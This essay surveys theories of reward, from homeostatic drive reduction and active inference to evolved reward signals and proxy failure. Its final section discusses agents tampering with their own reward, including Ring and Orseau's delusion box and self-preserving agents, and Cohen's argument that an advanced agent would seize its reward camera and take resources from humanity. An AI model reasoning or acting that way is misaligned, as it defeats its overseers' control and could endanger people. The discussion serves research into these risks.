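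*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward learning. As the title indicates, the dopamine responses depend on both the taste of salt and the animal's need for it. Keramati and Gutkin also list predictions that could have turned out to be wrong. For example, if each lever press suddenly delivers a smaller dose, their model predicts a short burst of pressing, while a feedback model predicts an immediate change to a steady higher rate.

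### Acting before the need arises

Animals often begin to correct a deviation before it happens. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented the same cue first. The rats' temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up when the cue appeared.

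Hull's theory has trouble explaining why a rat would warm itself before an ethanol injection, because warming up at a normal temperature increases its drive. Keramati and Gutkin's model can explain this because it also counts later deviations from normal temperature. Suppose the ethanol lowers the rat's temperature by 2 degrees, and the rat can warm itself by 1 degree beforehand. If it does nothing, its squared deviation is 0 before the injection and 4 after, for a total of 4. If it warms up first, the total is only 2, with 1 before and 1 after. In their simulations, agents that could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing learned to start warming.

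Physiologists call this kind of anticipatory control allostasis. In one influential account, the brain predicts a coming demand and moves the set point to prepare for it. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the set point stays fixed and the animal learns to anticipate the demand. As they read the first account, anticipatory responses are reflexes such as shivering. Their own model implies that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when it gets a signal that cold is coming.

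Fever is a harder case to decide. Kelkar (2021), in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, describes it as a change of target, in which chemicals from the immune system cause the brain to raise the temperature it defends. Yoshida and colleagues describe it as a detour, in which the body accepts a larger temperature error for a while because the heat helps clear the infection, which reduces the total error over time. People with a rising fever shiver and want blankets even though they are already warmer than usual, which is easier to explain if the target has moved. But the detour account could explain it too, if warmth becomes more rewarding during an infection because it helps clear the infection.

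### Set points for human goals

Animals receive no score from their environment, so they have to work out for themselves what the taste of an apple or the warmth of another body is worth. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox and propose solving it by extending set points from bodily needs to goals such as financial security, health or professional standing. On their account, the value of an outcome is how far it moves a person toward their current goals.

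Their example is a student choosing a career. To maximize reward by planning, she would have to compare a vast number of possible futures. They suggest that she first decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for exams instead of seeing friends. This seems true to how people pursue a career, but it moves the hard part to the first step, where she has to prefer law to medicine.

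The evidence for human set points is mixed. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study in which New York taxi drivers seemed to go home once they reached a daily earnings target, even on days when customers were plentiful. The economist Henry Farber later examined much larger sets of records and found that drivers mostly work more when they can earn more.

Juechems and Summerfield also describe an experiment from their own group in which people managed a virtual zoo of lions and elephants. On each turn, participants chose between offers of animals, and their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer species. Both the current imbalance and the size of the offers influenced their choices. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked how far each choice evened out the numbers, regardless of how many animals the zoo had. But the payment rule made balance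 profitable, so someone who cared only about money would have made similar choices. The researchers acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what they can conclude.

They accept that some choices don't work this way, because liking alone can drive some behavior, whatever the current distance from a set point. People buy shoes on impulse and eat dessert when they are full, and animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs.

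### Active inference and the dark room

The main rival theory, active inference, has no separate reward. It developed from the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent has a model that assigns a probability to each state it might be in, including states of its own body. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is its probability, so less probable states are more surprising. The agent acts to keep surprise low. For example, a person's model assigns a high probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees and a tiny one to 30 degrees, so someone who is getting cold puts on a coat to stay close to 37. Surprise is usually too difficult to compute exactly, so the agent minimizes an approximation called free energy.

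Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive and surprise are the same quantity. If the probability p of a bodily state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive, then surprise, −ln p, equals D plus a constant. The reward for moving from one state to another is then the natural logarithm of the new state's probability divided by the old state's. The first unit of food in the table above earned a reward of 5, so a deficit of 2 must be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as a deficit of 3.

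With this choice of probabilities, the two theories favor the same bodily states and differ mainly in mechanism. Keramati and Gutkin's agent has to compute a reward and learn from it, so they can draw on a large body of research on conditioning. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* builds on their model and interprets both the choice of actions and learning as ways of reducing surprise, which shows how far the two theories can overlap.

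A well-known objection is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Nothing happens in such a room, so nothing is surprising. Animals don't do this, and often seek out places where they can't predict what will happen.

Friston and others reply that surprise depends on the agent's model of what kind of creature it is. A mouse's model gives a high probability to being fed, so its hunger after a day in the dark room would be extremely surprising, and it would leave. A cave fish, whose model predicts a life in the dark, would have no reason to leave.

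The reply works, but its explanation depends mostly on the model's expectations, and these can't be ordinary predictions. A mouse that has been hungry every day of its life has good reason to predict that it will be hungry tomorrow, but it looks for food anyway. The probability in the formula has to represent the state the mouse's body should be in, as a set point does. Keramati and Gutkin therefore interpret it as the range of states that a species has come to occupy through evolution.

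Their own theory faces a version of the same objection. Any change makes an animal at its set points worse off, so a mouse that is warm and fed should stay in its burrow. The theory can explain some exploring, because the mouse will get hungry again and looking around beforehand may help it find its next meal, but only as much as future needs justify. Later versions of active inference give a separate value to actions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about the world, so the dark room becomes unattractive once the agent knows what is in it.

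### A reward from the chance of staying alive

Some researchers doubt that bodies have set points. They think a variable such as body weight settles where opposing influences balance, much as a lake's level settles where inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the mathematics is the same, because one can write a drive function for such a system with its lowest value at the settling point. But one could also write a drive function for the lake, and a drought is not a failure for the lake. Something more has to make a deviation bad for the animal, and the obvious candidate is the risk that the animal will die.

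Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derives a reward from that possibility. Suppose that in each state the agent has some probability of surviving the next step. Its probability of surviving a whole series of states is the product of these numbers. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.405. Reinforcement learning adds rewards instead of multiplying them, and logarithms turn products into sums. The reward is therefore

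r = ln P(alive at the next step)

In the example, the rewards are −0.105, −0.105 and −0.693. They add up to about −0.904, which is the logarithm of 0.405. The best possible reward is 0, which the agent gets when survival is certain.

Yoshida tested this on an agent with a battery in a 3 × 3 grid. The battery loses one percentage point per step. One kind of object adds 5 points, and another is poison. At battery level E, the agent survives the next step with probability exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), and eating poison halves that probability. The logarithm of the battery term is −(E − 60)²/1000, which falls with the square of the battery's distance from a set point of 60. At a level of 40, the agent has a 67 percent chance of surviving the step and gets a reward of −0.4.

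At first, the agent didn't know which object was food. It learned to keep its battery near 60 and to eat more food. The median number of poisonous objects it ate was zero. Agents that acted at random typically lasted no more than about 25 steps.

This reward is closely tied to survival, but it is still a proxy. It measures the average logarithm of the survival probability, which Yoshida treats as a lower bound on the logarithm of the true probability. The two can rank options differently. Suppose one option gives a 40 percent chance of survival, and another gives either a 90 or a 10 percent chance, depending on a coin toss. The second is better because its overall chance is 50 percent. But its average logarithm is −1.20, compared with −0.92 for the first, so the first gets the higher reward. The reward is also never positive, so an agent that stopped counting at death could raise its total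 by dying early. Yoshida avoids this by adding up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent would have survived them.

Survival can also require a gamble that would increase a squared drive. Juechems and Summerfield mention birds that make risky foraging choices at dusk to store enough energy for a cold night. Suppose a bird needs three more units of food and can have either two units for certain or a coin toss between four and none. The certain option leaves a squared deviation of 1, and the toss leaves 1 or 9, for an average of 5. A bird that minimizes the drive therefore takes the certain option and probably freezes. If the bird's chance of surviving the night is 90 percent with enough food and 10 percent without, Yoshida's reward is higher for the toss (−1.20) than for the certain option (−2.30). Juechems and Summerfield treat the birds' risky foraging as a natural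 fit for set points, but it fits only if the drive has a steep step at the amount the bird needs.

The agent also has to know its chance of survival in each state, and it can't learn that by dying. Yoshida assumes the agent has this knowledge and suggests evolution could supply it. In the simulation, Yoshida supplied the knowledge, including the best battery level of 60.

Keramati and Gutkin argue that an animal can avoid lethal states without knowing about them. In their simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit at a time, at first in random directions. Each step away from the set point brought a small punishment, so the agent became less likely to repeat it. Over a million steps, the agent was never more than 40 units from the set point. This works when danger comes gradually and the animal can still return to safety, as with mild cold, but it doesn't help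 an animal about to eat its first poisonous berry.

Even a perfect measure of survival would not account for everything animals do. Parents in some species die for their young, and Keramati and Gutkin accept that survival may be a means to reproduction.

### Curiosity and ambition

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system, which leaves out novelty and the company of others. Juechems and Summerfield give the examples of a kitten chasing string and a commuter doing a crossword. Neither activity brings a known bodily variable back into range.

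Curiosity may still serve the body indirectly. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding a curiosity bonus to the homeostatic reward, because an animal that has found water still needs to explore to find food. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues searched over reward functions, the best one made agents keep opening boxes that had never contained food. Both studies explain why curiosity is useful, but not how it could be a return to a set point.

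One could also treat curiosity as a separate need. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues gave a simulated agent three internal variables, nutrition, stamina and restlessness. Restlessness builds up over time and has a set point like the others, although the agent doesn't need to control it to survive. Kelkar goes much further and treats habits, career goals and even completing a thought as set points. If a theorist can add a new variable for each new behavior, the theory will fit any behavior. A need for novelty would be a real hypothesis if it came with the other signs of a need. It should grow when an animal has been confined somewhere dull and fade after the animal has explored.

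Some ambitions don't fade when people satisfy them. Juechems and Summerfield admit that a set point for wealth sounds odd, since people who get richer often go on wanting more. Similarly, a climber who reaches a summit may start planning for a higher one. If the set point has moved, the theory needs a rule for how set points move, which Keramati and Gutkin leave to future work. The explanation may also be circular for goals like these, because in reinforcement learning people choose goals for the reward they expect, while in the homeostatic account reward is progress toward a goal. Juechems and Summerfield don't know how people set their goals, but they suspect that the process is partly arbitrary.

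## Where do an organism's set points come from, and when do its signals fail?

Keramati and Gutkin's formula explains how an animal returns to its set points but takes the set points as given. The usual explanation for them is evolution. Animals that defended a workable body temperature left more offspring than those that defended a bad one, and their descendants inherited the setting. Ackley and Littman tested a version of this idea in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) by checking whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback.

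### Agents that inherit their judgments

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the simulation. Agents move around a grid that contains food, predators and hiding places. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or a predator catches it. Once it has stored enough energy, it can reproduce by copying its genes with random mutations, or by mixing them with those of a nearby agent. Some agents live long enough to leave more copies of their genes than others, without anyone scoring them.

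Each agent has two small neural networks, programs that turn input numbers into outputs through adjustable weights. The evaluation network takes in what the agent sees and how much energy it has, and produces a number for how good the situation is. Its weights come from the genes and never change during the agent's life. The action network uses the same information to choose a move. Its starting weights are also inherited, but learning changes them. The signal for learning is

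reinforcement = evaluation now − evaluation one step ago

If a move raises the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar situations. The reward for reducing a drive has the same form, but here mutation and selection can change what the agent treats as an improvement. An agent born with a network that rates food as bad would learn to avoid food and probably starve before passing that network on.

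Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could only learn or only evolve, and measured roughly how long each kind lasted before dying out. Populations that could do both lasted longest. Those that could only learn came close behind, and those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

The original study reported no statistical tests and left out details needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the simulation as closely as they could and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, capping each run at 2,000 steps.

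| Population | Average survival in steps |
| --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

Populations that both learned and evolved again lasted longest, but only 6 percent longer than those that only learned. Populations that evolved without learning died out sooner than those that moved at random. The short runs may partly explain these results, since the original study reported some of its effects after more than 3 million steps. The agent's design also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of weighted rules, populations that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the network populations that both learned and evolved. The comparison is therefore modest evidence that selection can supply a useful internal reward signal.

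In early generations, the genes for judging nearby food stayed much the same across the population, while the genes for initial behavior varied. Agents still had to learn to approach food, so a mutation that spoiled the judgment was harmful. In later generations, the behavior genes became more uniform and the judgment genes began to vary. Ackley and Littman concluded that agents now approached food from birth and no longer needed the judgment to learn to do so.

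This is a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a species evolve an inborn version of what its members once had to learn. A 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan shows how it can work. Each individual has 20 connections, and only one of about a million on-off combinations is useful. Genes fix some connections and leave the rest open, and the individual gets 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. An individual with ten connections fixed correctly and ten open has about a 62 percent chance of finding the useful combination. Without the guesses, having half the connections right would give no advantage, so selection could not build on partial success. In the experiments, individuals with every connection correct from birth evolved only when learning was possible.

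Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analyzed the effect in the food-seeking agents or measured its strength. The original study also reported "shielding," in which good inborn behavior protects a bad evaluation network from selection. An agent that heads for food by instinct can survive even if its evaluation network has come to rate food poorly. An inherited evaluation network can therefore deteriorate unnoticed, and the damage may appear only when the agent has to learn something new from it.

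### Does evolution have an objective?

When engineers evolve a reward, they decide what counts as fit. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, tested eight reward signals for the video game Pong against the goals of winning, losing and keeping the ball in play. Each goal ended up with a different signal, and the one for losing was always zero. Nobody chose a goal for the agents in the food-and-predator world or for animals.

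Many biologists would still say that evolution tends to maximize fitness. Suppose one inherited type leaves 1 percent more offspring than another in every generation. After 1,000 generations, the ratio of the first type to the second has grown about 21,000-fold. If they share a habitat with limited room, the second type all but disappears, even though it could survive and breed. The same process acting on many genes produces animals that behave as if they were designed to leave as many descendants as possible. This is why Singh and colleagues could treat hunger as the solution to an optimization problem.

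Hamidi and Deacon think this picture leaves out half of evolution. As in their argument against Completeness, they treat survival as a threshold to pass. Some evolutionary programs work this way. They let any individual that meets a minimum standard reproduce, and they can produce many ways of meeting it instead of one best way. Living things also escape competition by moving into new niches, which changes the environment for everything around them. Chance alters gene frequencies as well.

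The two views conflict less than they seem, because Hamidi and Deacon accept fitness-driven optimization as one of two processes behind adaptation, alongside the production of diversity. The threshold for survival also moves, as in the example above, where the second type was good enough until a slightly better competitor arrived. Selection within a niche can therefore be relentless even if survival is, strictly speaking, pass or fail.

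But relentless selection doesn't necessarily improve anything overall. In a forest, a tree that grows taller than its neighbors gets more light, so selection favors height. Once all the trees are taller, each has put more resources into wood but gets no more light than before. Fitness in this sense is relative to current rivals, whereas a designer's score applies the same standard to every agent. We should therefore expect an animal's set points to have been better than the available alternatives where its ancestors lived, but not necessarily to be the best possible or to suit the animal now.

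### What evolution takes for granted

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that homeostatic theories, which explain reward by set points and set points by evolution, need to go further back. Natural selection requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain where the first such things came from. Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in the physics of systems that keep themselves going.

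A candle flame keeps its shape for hours by drawing in air and melting wax, but it burns its fuel as fast as it can and does nothing to preserve the supply. A bacterium also burns fuel, but it uses some of the energy to rebuild the parts that keep it going. Hamidi and Deacon propose that the simplest system of this kind would combine two chemical processes, an idea they call autogenesis. In one process, molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell. Either process alone would soon run out of material. But if the first also makes the material for the shell, the shell forms around the reactions, holds their ingredients together and keeps the reactions from running out of control. When the shell breaks, the reactions start again and build another.

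On this view, the system can fail in a way that a lake in a drought can't, because if it breaks down permanently, the process that repairs it also stops. Its standard of success comes from what it does rather than from an engineer. Set points for temperature or blood sugar would be later, more elaborate ways of keeping such a system going.

A skeptic could answer that the repair is only chemistry, and that calling it success adds nothing to the description. The proposal also covers much less than an animal. Hamidi and Deacon say they haven't shown how such a process could start natural selection within a brain, and that it wouldn't amount to a theory of human agency. At most, the proposal explains why an organism has something to lose. We would still need evolution to explain why people maintain a body temperature of 37 degrees and not 35.

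### Fullness and pleasure as proxies

Feeling full indicates that an animal has eaten enough, eating enough helps it survive, and surviving gives it a chance to reproduce. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes biological goals as nested in this way, with the goal at one level serving as a proxy at the next. Any of these links can fail. For example, a well-fed animal that neither breeds nor helps its relatives to breed has a fitness of zero.

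Sweetness is a proxy for energy. Receptors on the tongue respond to molecules of a certain shape, and for most of human history those were mainly sugars. Aspartame fits the same receptors and tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so the amount in a drink supplies almost no energy. The receptor's signal therefore fails to indicate what it evolved to detect, but this suits people who buy diet drinks to get the taste without the calories. John and colleagues call this proxy appropriation.

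Animals respond to exaggerated signals without planning to. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, a shorebird, will try to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own rather than on a normal one. Biologists call the oversized egg a supernormal stimulus. In nature, a rule such as "prefer the bigger egg" could work well because no bird laid an egg big enough to make it fail. In Australia, male jewel beetles have tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown, shiny and dimpled like a female beetle but much larger.

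Drugs act further inside the animal, on signals in the brain. John and colleagues describe dopamine as one of the brain's proxies for value. Unexpected rewards trigger bursts of dopamine, which strengthen the connections behind whatever the animal was perceiving or doing. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens its response to the drug as if something valuable had happened. Repeated use also makes the system less sensitive, so the person needs a larger dose for the same effect and finds food, company and work less appealing.

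The most direct demonstration came in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them press a lever to deliver a brief current. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed hundreds of times an hour, and they soon stopped when the researchers turned the current off. In later experiments, some rats that had only a short time each day to choose between food and stimulation chose stimulation even as they starved.

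The current did not correct any shortage in the rat's body, so nothing like fullness built up to end the pressing. Unlike a sweetener, which gives the tongue a misleading input, the electrode produced the brain's response with no sensory input at all. The lever pressing shows only that the rat would work for the current, although people often call these sites pleasure centers. Research on dopamine separates wanting from liking and associates dopamine mainly with wanting, so an animal may pursue something intensely without enjoying it much.

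### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues think the mechanism behind all these cases also causes failures in offices and governments. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some people bred rats for their tails.

Officials used tails as a proxy because they couldn't count the living rats. More generally, the theory holds that anything that rewards or selects others must rely on what it can observe, can't foresee every consequence, and has to reduce its observations to a ranking in order to choose. A proxy is under pressure to fail when it has consequences for those it measures and can be raised in ways that don't serve the goal. This doesn't require anyone to intend to cheat, because random variation will eventually produce easy ways of raising the proxy,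 and selection or learning will then spread them.

| System | Proxy | What it stands for | How it can fail | What limits the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain | Dopamine signal | The person's well-being or fitness | Addiction | Self-control, laws and customs |
| Company | Number of sales calls | Profit | Staff cut calls short and sell less | Managers' checks, and finally bankruptcy |
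| Opossum litter | Speed in reaching a teat | A healthy infant | Infants put growth into their forelimbs at the expense of the rest | Selection on the mothers |

The opossum example comes from an observation of 18 newborns racing for 13 teats. It is the weakest of the three, because a newborn needs strong forelimbs to reach the pouch at all. Pregnancy is a better example. Mothers' bodies once used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved a mimic of the hormone, mothers' bodies came to require more, and human embryos now produce the mimic in very large quantities. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a proxy treadmill.

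The last column of the table explains why animals aren't misled by their signals all the time. An animal whose signals mislead it badly leaves fewer descendants, just as a company that rewards the wrong things may go bankrupt. But natural selection takes generations to correct the signals, so they are most likely to fail when something new appears, like a purified drug, or when another organism is evolving to exploit them.

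Critics have attacked several parts of the theory. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that people who take drugs show by taking them that they prefer to, so there is no separate goal that the brain's signals could fail to track. John and colleagues reply that this rules out failure by definition. But they need an independent way to say what the person's goal is, and the diet drink shows how much depends on which goal they choose. The problem is worse for evolution, because they describe it as having a goal only for convenience.

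Many evolutionary biologists also expect signals that persist to be mostly reliable, because selection should have removed the unreliable ones. John and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the system has reached a stable state, which may never happen in an arms race.

One commentary published with the article argues that academic life has already gone beyond what the theory describes. Scientists, journals and universities cause each other's proxies to fail, outsiders profit from the result, and some proxies replace the goal. A model of one regulator rewarding a group of agents would not capture this. Another commentary observes that institutions usually adopt metrics because they distrust personal judgment as unfair or corrupt, so giving up a metric would bring back the problem it was adopted to solve.

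The theory is also better at explaining failures after they happen than at predicting them. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested its central hypothesis, that proxies fail more readily in more complex systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts more specifically that whatever the proxy omits will suffer if it competes with the proxy for a limited resource. Addiction fits this prediction, since time and attention spent on the drug aren't available for anything else.

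### Could designers copy the human signal?

The human reward system has flaws, but it produces people who mostly look after themselves and often care about others, so it might be a good model for an artificial agent. To copy it, a designer would first have to find out what it rewards. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that watching behavior isn't enough, because actions depend on beliefs as well as values. Suppose someone will pay up to $2 for a raffle ticket. They may think they have a 20 percent chance of winning a prize they value at $10, or a 50 percent chance of winning one they value at $4. Without separate knowledge of their beliefs, an observer couldn't tell which explanation is right, however many similar purchases they saw.

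Sennesh and Ramstead think asking people doesn't solve the problem either, because self-reports measure people's preferences poorly. Training a system on human ratings replaces the reward function with raters, but doesn't explain what the raters' own judgments are based on. Sennesh and Ramstead propose studying how feelings of good and bad arise from the state of the body, starting with a very simple animal.

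Their choice is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long whose nervous system researchers have mapped completely. It finds food by following chemical traces. Some of its sensory neurons appear to respond to relative change, which gives a candidate for its reward:

r = rate of change of log γ

where γ is the concentration of the attractive substance at the worm's position, weighted by the worm's current needs. A rise from 10 to 11 units produces the same total signal as a rise from 100 to 110, about 0.095 in each case. If the worm's needs stay the same and it crawls to a richer spot and back again, the rewards cancel, as they did for the bicycle with potential-based shaping.

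The worm suits this research because it doesn't seem to learn that one event predicts a later one. Its movements reflect what it senses now, so researchers don't have to work out what it expects. The method may therefore be hard to extend to people, who get up early for pay they will receive next month. Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that the brain reused the mechanisms for moving through space to regulate the body's internal state, and that learning about the future came later. Direct evidence for this in vertebrates is still limited.

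A designer would probably care most about the part of the reward signal that makes people kind, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody yet understands it. He places the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and complains that neuroscientists interested in AI mostly study how rewards change the rest of the brain, not how the brain computes them. The reward function somehow leads to compassion and respect for social norms, at least some of the time. Byrnes has proposed mechanisms for this but says they need much more experimental evidence, including detailed maps of how the relevant neurons connect.

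Until someone has that evidence, designers can't tell which parts of the human signal to copy. Hunger and pain are easier to imitate, but on their own they would give an agent reasons to look after only itself. Copying everything would bring in the sweet tooth and the vulnerability to drugs, and it still wouldn't guarantee compassion, since cruel people presumably have much the same hypothalamus and brainstem as kind ones.

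## Does a trained agent pursue its reward, and what if it can alter the signal?

Even if an agent learned from a perfect copy of the human reward signal, the signal alone would not determine what the agent came to want. People learn from pleasure and pain, but many would refuse a brain electrode like the one that kept rats pressing a lever while they starved. Some researchers expect a capable artificial agent to accept the electrode, because they think it would come to pursue the reward signal itself and try to control whatever produces it. Others think reward shapes an agent's goals without becoming the goal.

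### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. Their agents, all variants of the idealized learner AIXI, choose the action with the highest expected utility but differ in what they count as utility.

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. If the world produces an observation e, the agent receives d(e), where d is a program the agent has chosen. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged.

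| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward, which is part of what it observes | Yes, to give itself the top reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal as soon as possible, judged by its observations | Yes, to produce observations that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
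| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because it learns nothing about the world from its own program's output |

For the reinforcement learning agent, let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box earns at least P per step on average. Not using it earns at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

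P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 per step by honest work would switch by the time it was 67 percent sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 would switch by the time it was 91 percent sure.

A goal-seeking agent, which has a goal instead of a reward, can also deceive itself. Ring and Orseau define its goal by what it observes, so an agent that is supposed to build a house can alter its observations to show a finished one. They conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent has any real interest in its environment, but that agent wouldn't be trying to build the house.

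Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. Once an agent can give itself the maximum reward, it can lose only the ability to keep doing so. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's program is one that makes the box output zero forever. The optimal reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive accurate information about the world, so it could defend itself much better than an addict could.

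These agents maximize their inputs by definition, so the result shows what an agent would do if it wanted reward above all else, but not whether training would produce such an agent.

### The number on the box and the number on the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably adopt this goal after considering the evidence. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple version of the argument. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that reports how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward.

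The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number the box displays or the number the camera sees. Suppose it initially considers the first hypothesis 99 times as likely. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well, so after a million rewards the odds are still 99 to 1.

The agent can test whether its reward follows the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the first explanation. This would happen even if the box always displayed the correct number.

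Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the box usually shows 0.6, the agent loses at most 0.6 by spending one step on the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, it can then get 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. When that hypothesis has a probability of 1 percent, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 per remaining step, so the test is worthwhile if more than 150 steps remain. An agent that considered only the next ten steps wouldn't run it.

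After the test, the agent would try to make sure the camera records a 1 forever. According to The Conversation, it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or interfering people, and would eventually leave humanity too little to survive.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
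2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that its goal concerns the physical reward signal.
4. It can test that idea cheaply.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win.

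The last two assumptions concern whether the agent could take control despite human opposition, and Cohen applies the argument only to systems capable of taking over the world. He also accepts that some designs avoid the problem. An agent that has only ever played chess may be strongly biased toward treating the world as just a chessboard, which violates the third assumption. The fourth may fail if the agent has a short planning horizon, as in the calculation above. Cohen doubts that developers will accept such limits, because people will want agents that work in the real world and plan far ahead.

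### How reward could shape an agent without becoming its goal

Also in 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not what a trained agent optimizes for. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. A person who cared only about reward would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself.

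Turner argues that during training, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. At those moments, the robot's neural network is processing the trash, the can and the position of its arm, so the learning algorithm strengthens computations that are mostly about trash. Later, the robot learns that the button causes the reward. It could then expect that pressing the button would only make it more inclined to press it again. That knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward.

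Training selects agents for earning reward, but this doesn't show that they will want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

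Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, provided the agent tries every action often enough, including any that would let it take control of the reward signal. An agent in the real world can't do this, because some of those actions would destroy it.

Turner's 2022 argument focused on agents that learn a policy directly, without planning, and he agrees that AIXI would seek reward. He has since withdrawn his assumption that agents would develop other goals before they had any idea of reward, as children come to love their friends long before they hear about dopamine. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can then be present from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward seeking more likely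 than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

### Plans judged by a learned value function

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent that plans ahead generally isn't trying to maximize the reward signal, even though it compares possible futures by how much reward it expects from them. It can't use the true reward function to evaluate a plan it hasn't carried out, so it uses its learned value function, which Byrnes thinks of as the agent's desires. The reward comes after the agent acts, and corrects those desires if it differs from what the agent expected.

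His example is a person who avoids a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become an addict. Suppose their value function rates taking the drug at −5, while the actual reward would be +10. One dose would produce an error of 15 and push the rating up sharply, but the person never takes the drug, so the rating doesn't change. Some people also change their own rewards to fit their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

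The person may be glad of this, but an engineer who wrote the reward function would see an agent that ignores the function and even edits it. Byrnes describes this behavior as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits the rewards in training but differs from the intended goal in new situations.

He also explains why an agent that learns about its reward signal may not come to desire it. A child discovers that candy brings a reward of 5, for example, and years later learns that candy works by causing certain signals in the brain. Eating candy still brings the expected 5, so there is no prediction error to correct. The child still desires candy and forms no new desire for the brain signals. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking, in which an animal that already predicts a reward from one cue learns little about a second cue presented alongside it.

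Byrnes distinguishes a weak desire for reward, in which the agent prefers more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak form, because food, friendship and many other things also get credit when a reward arrives.

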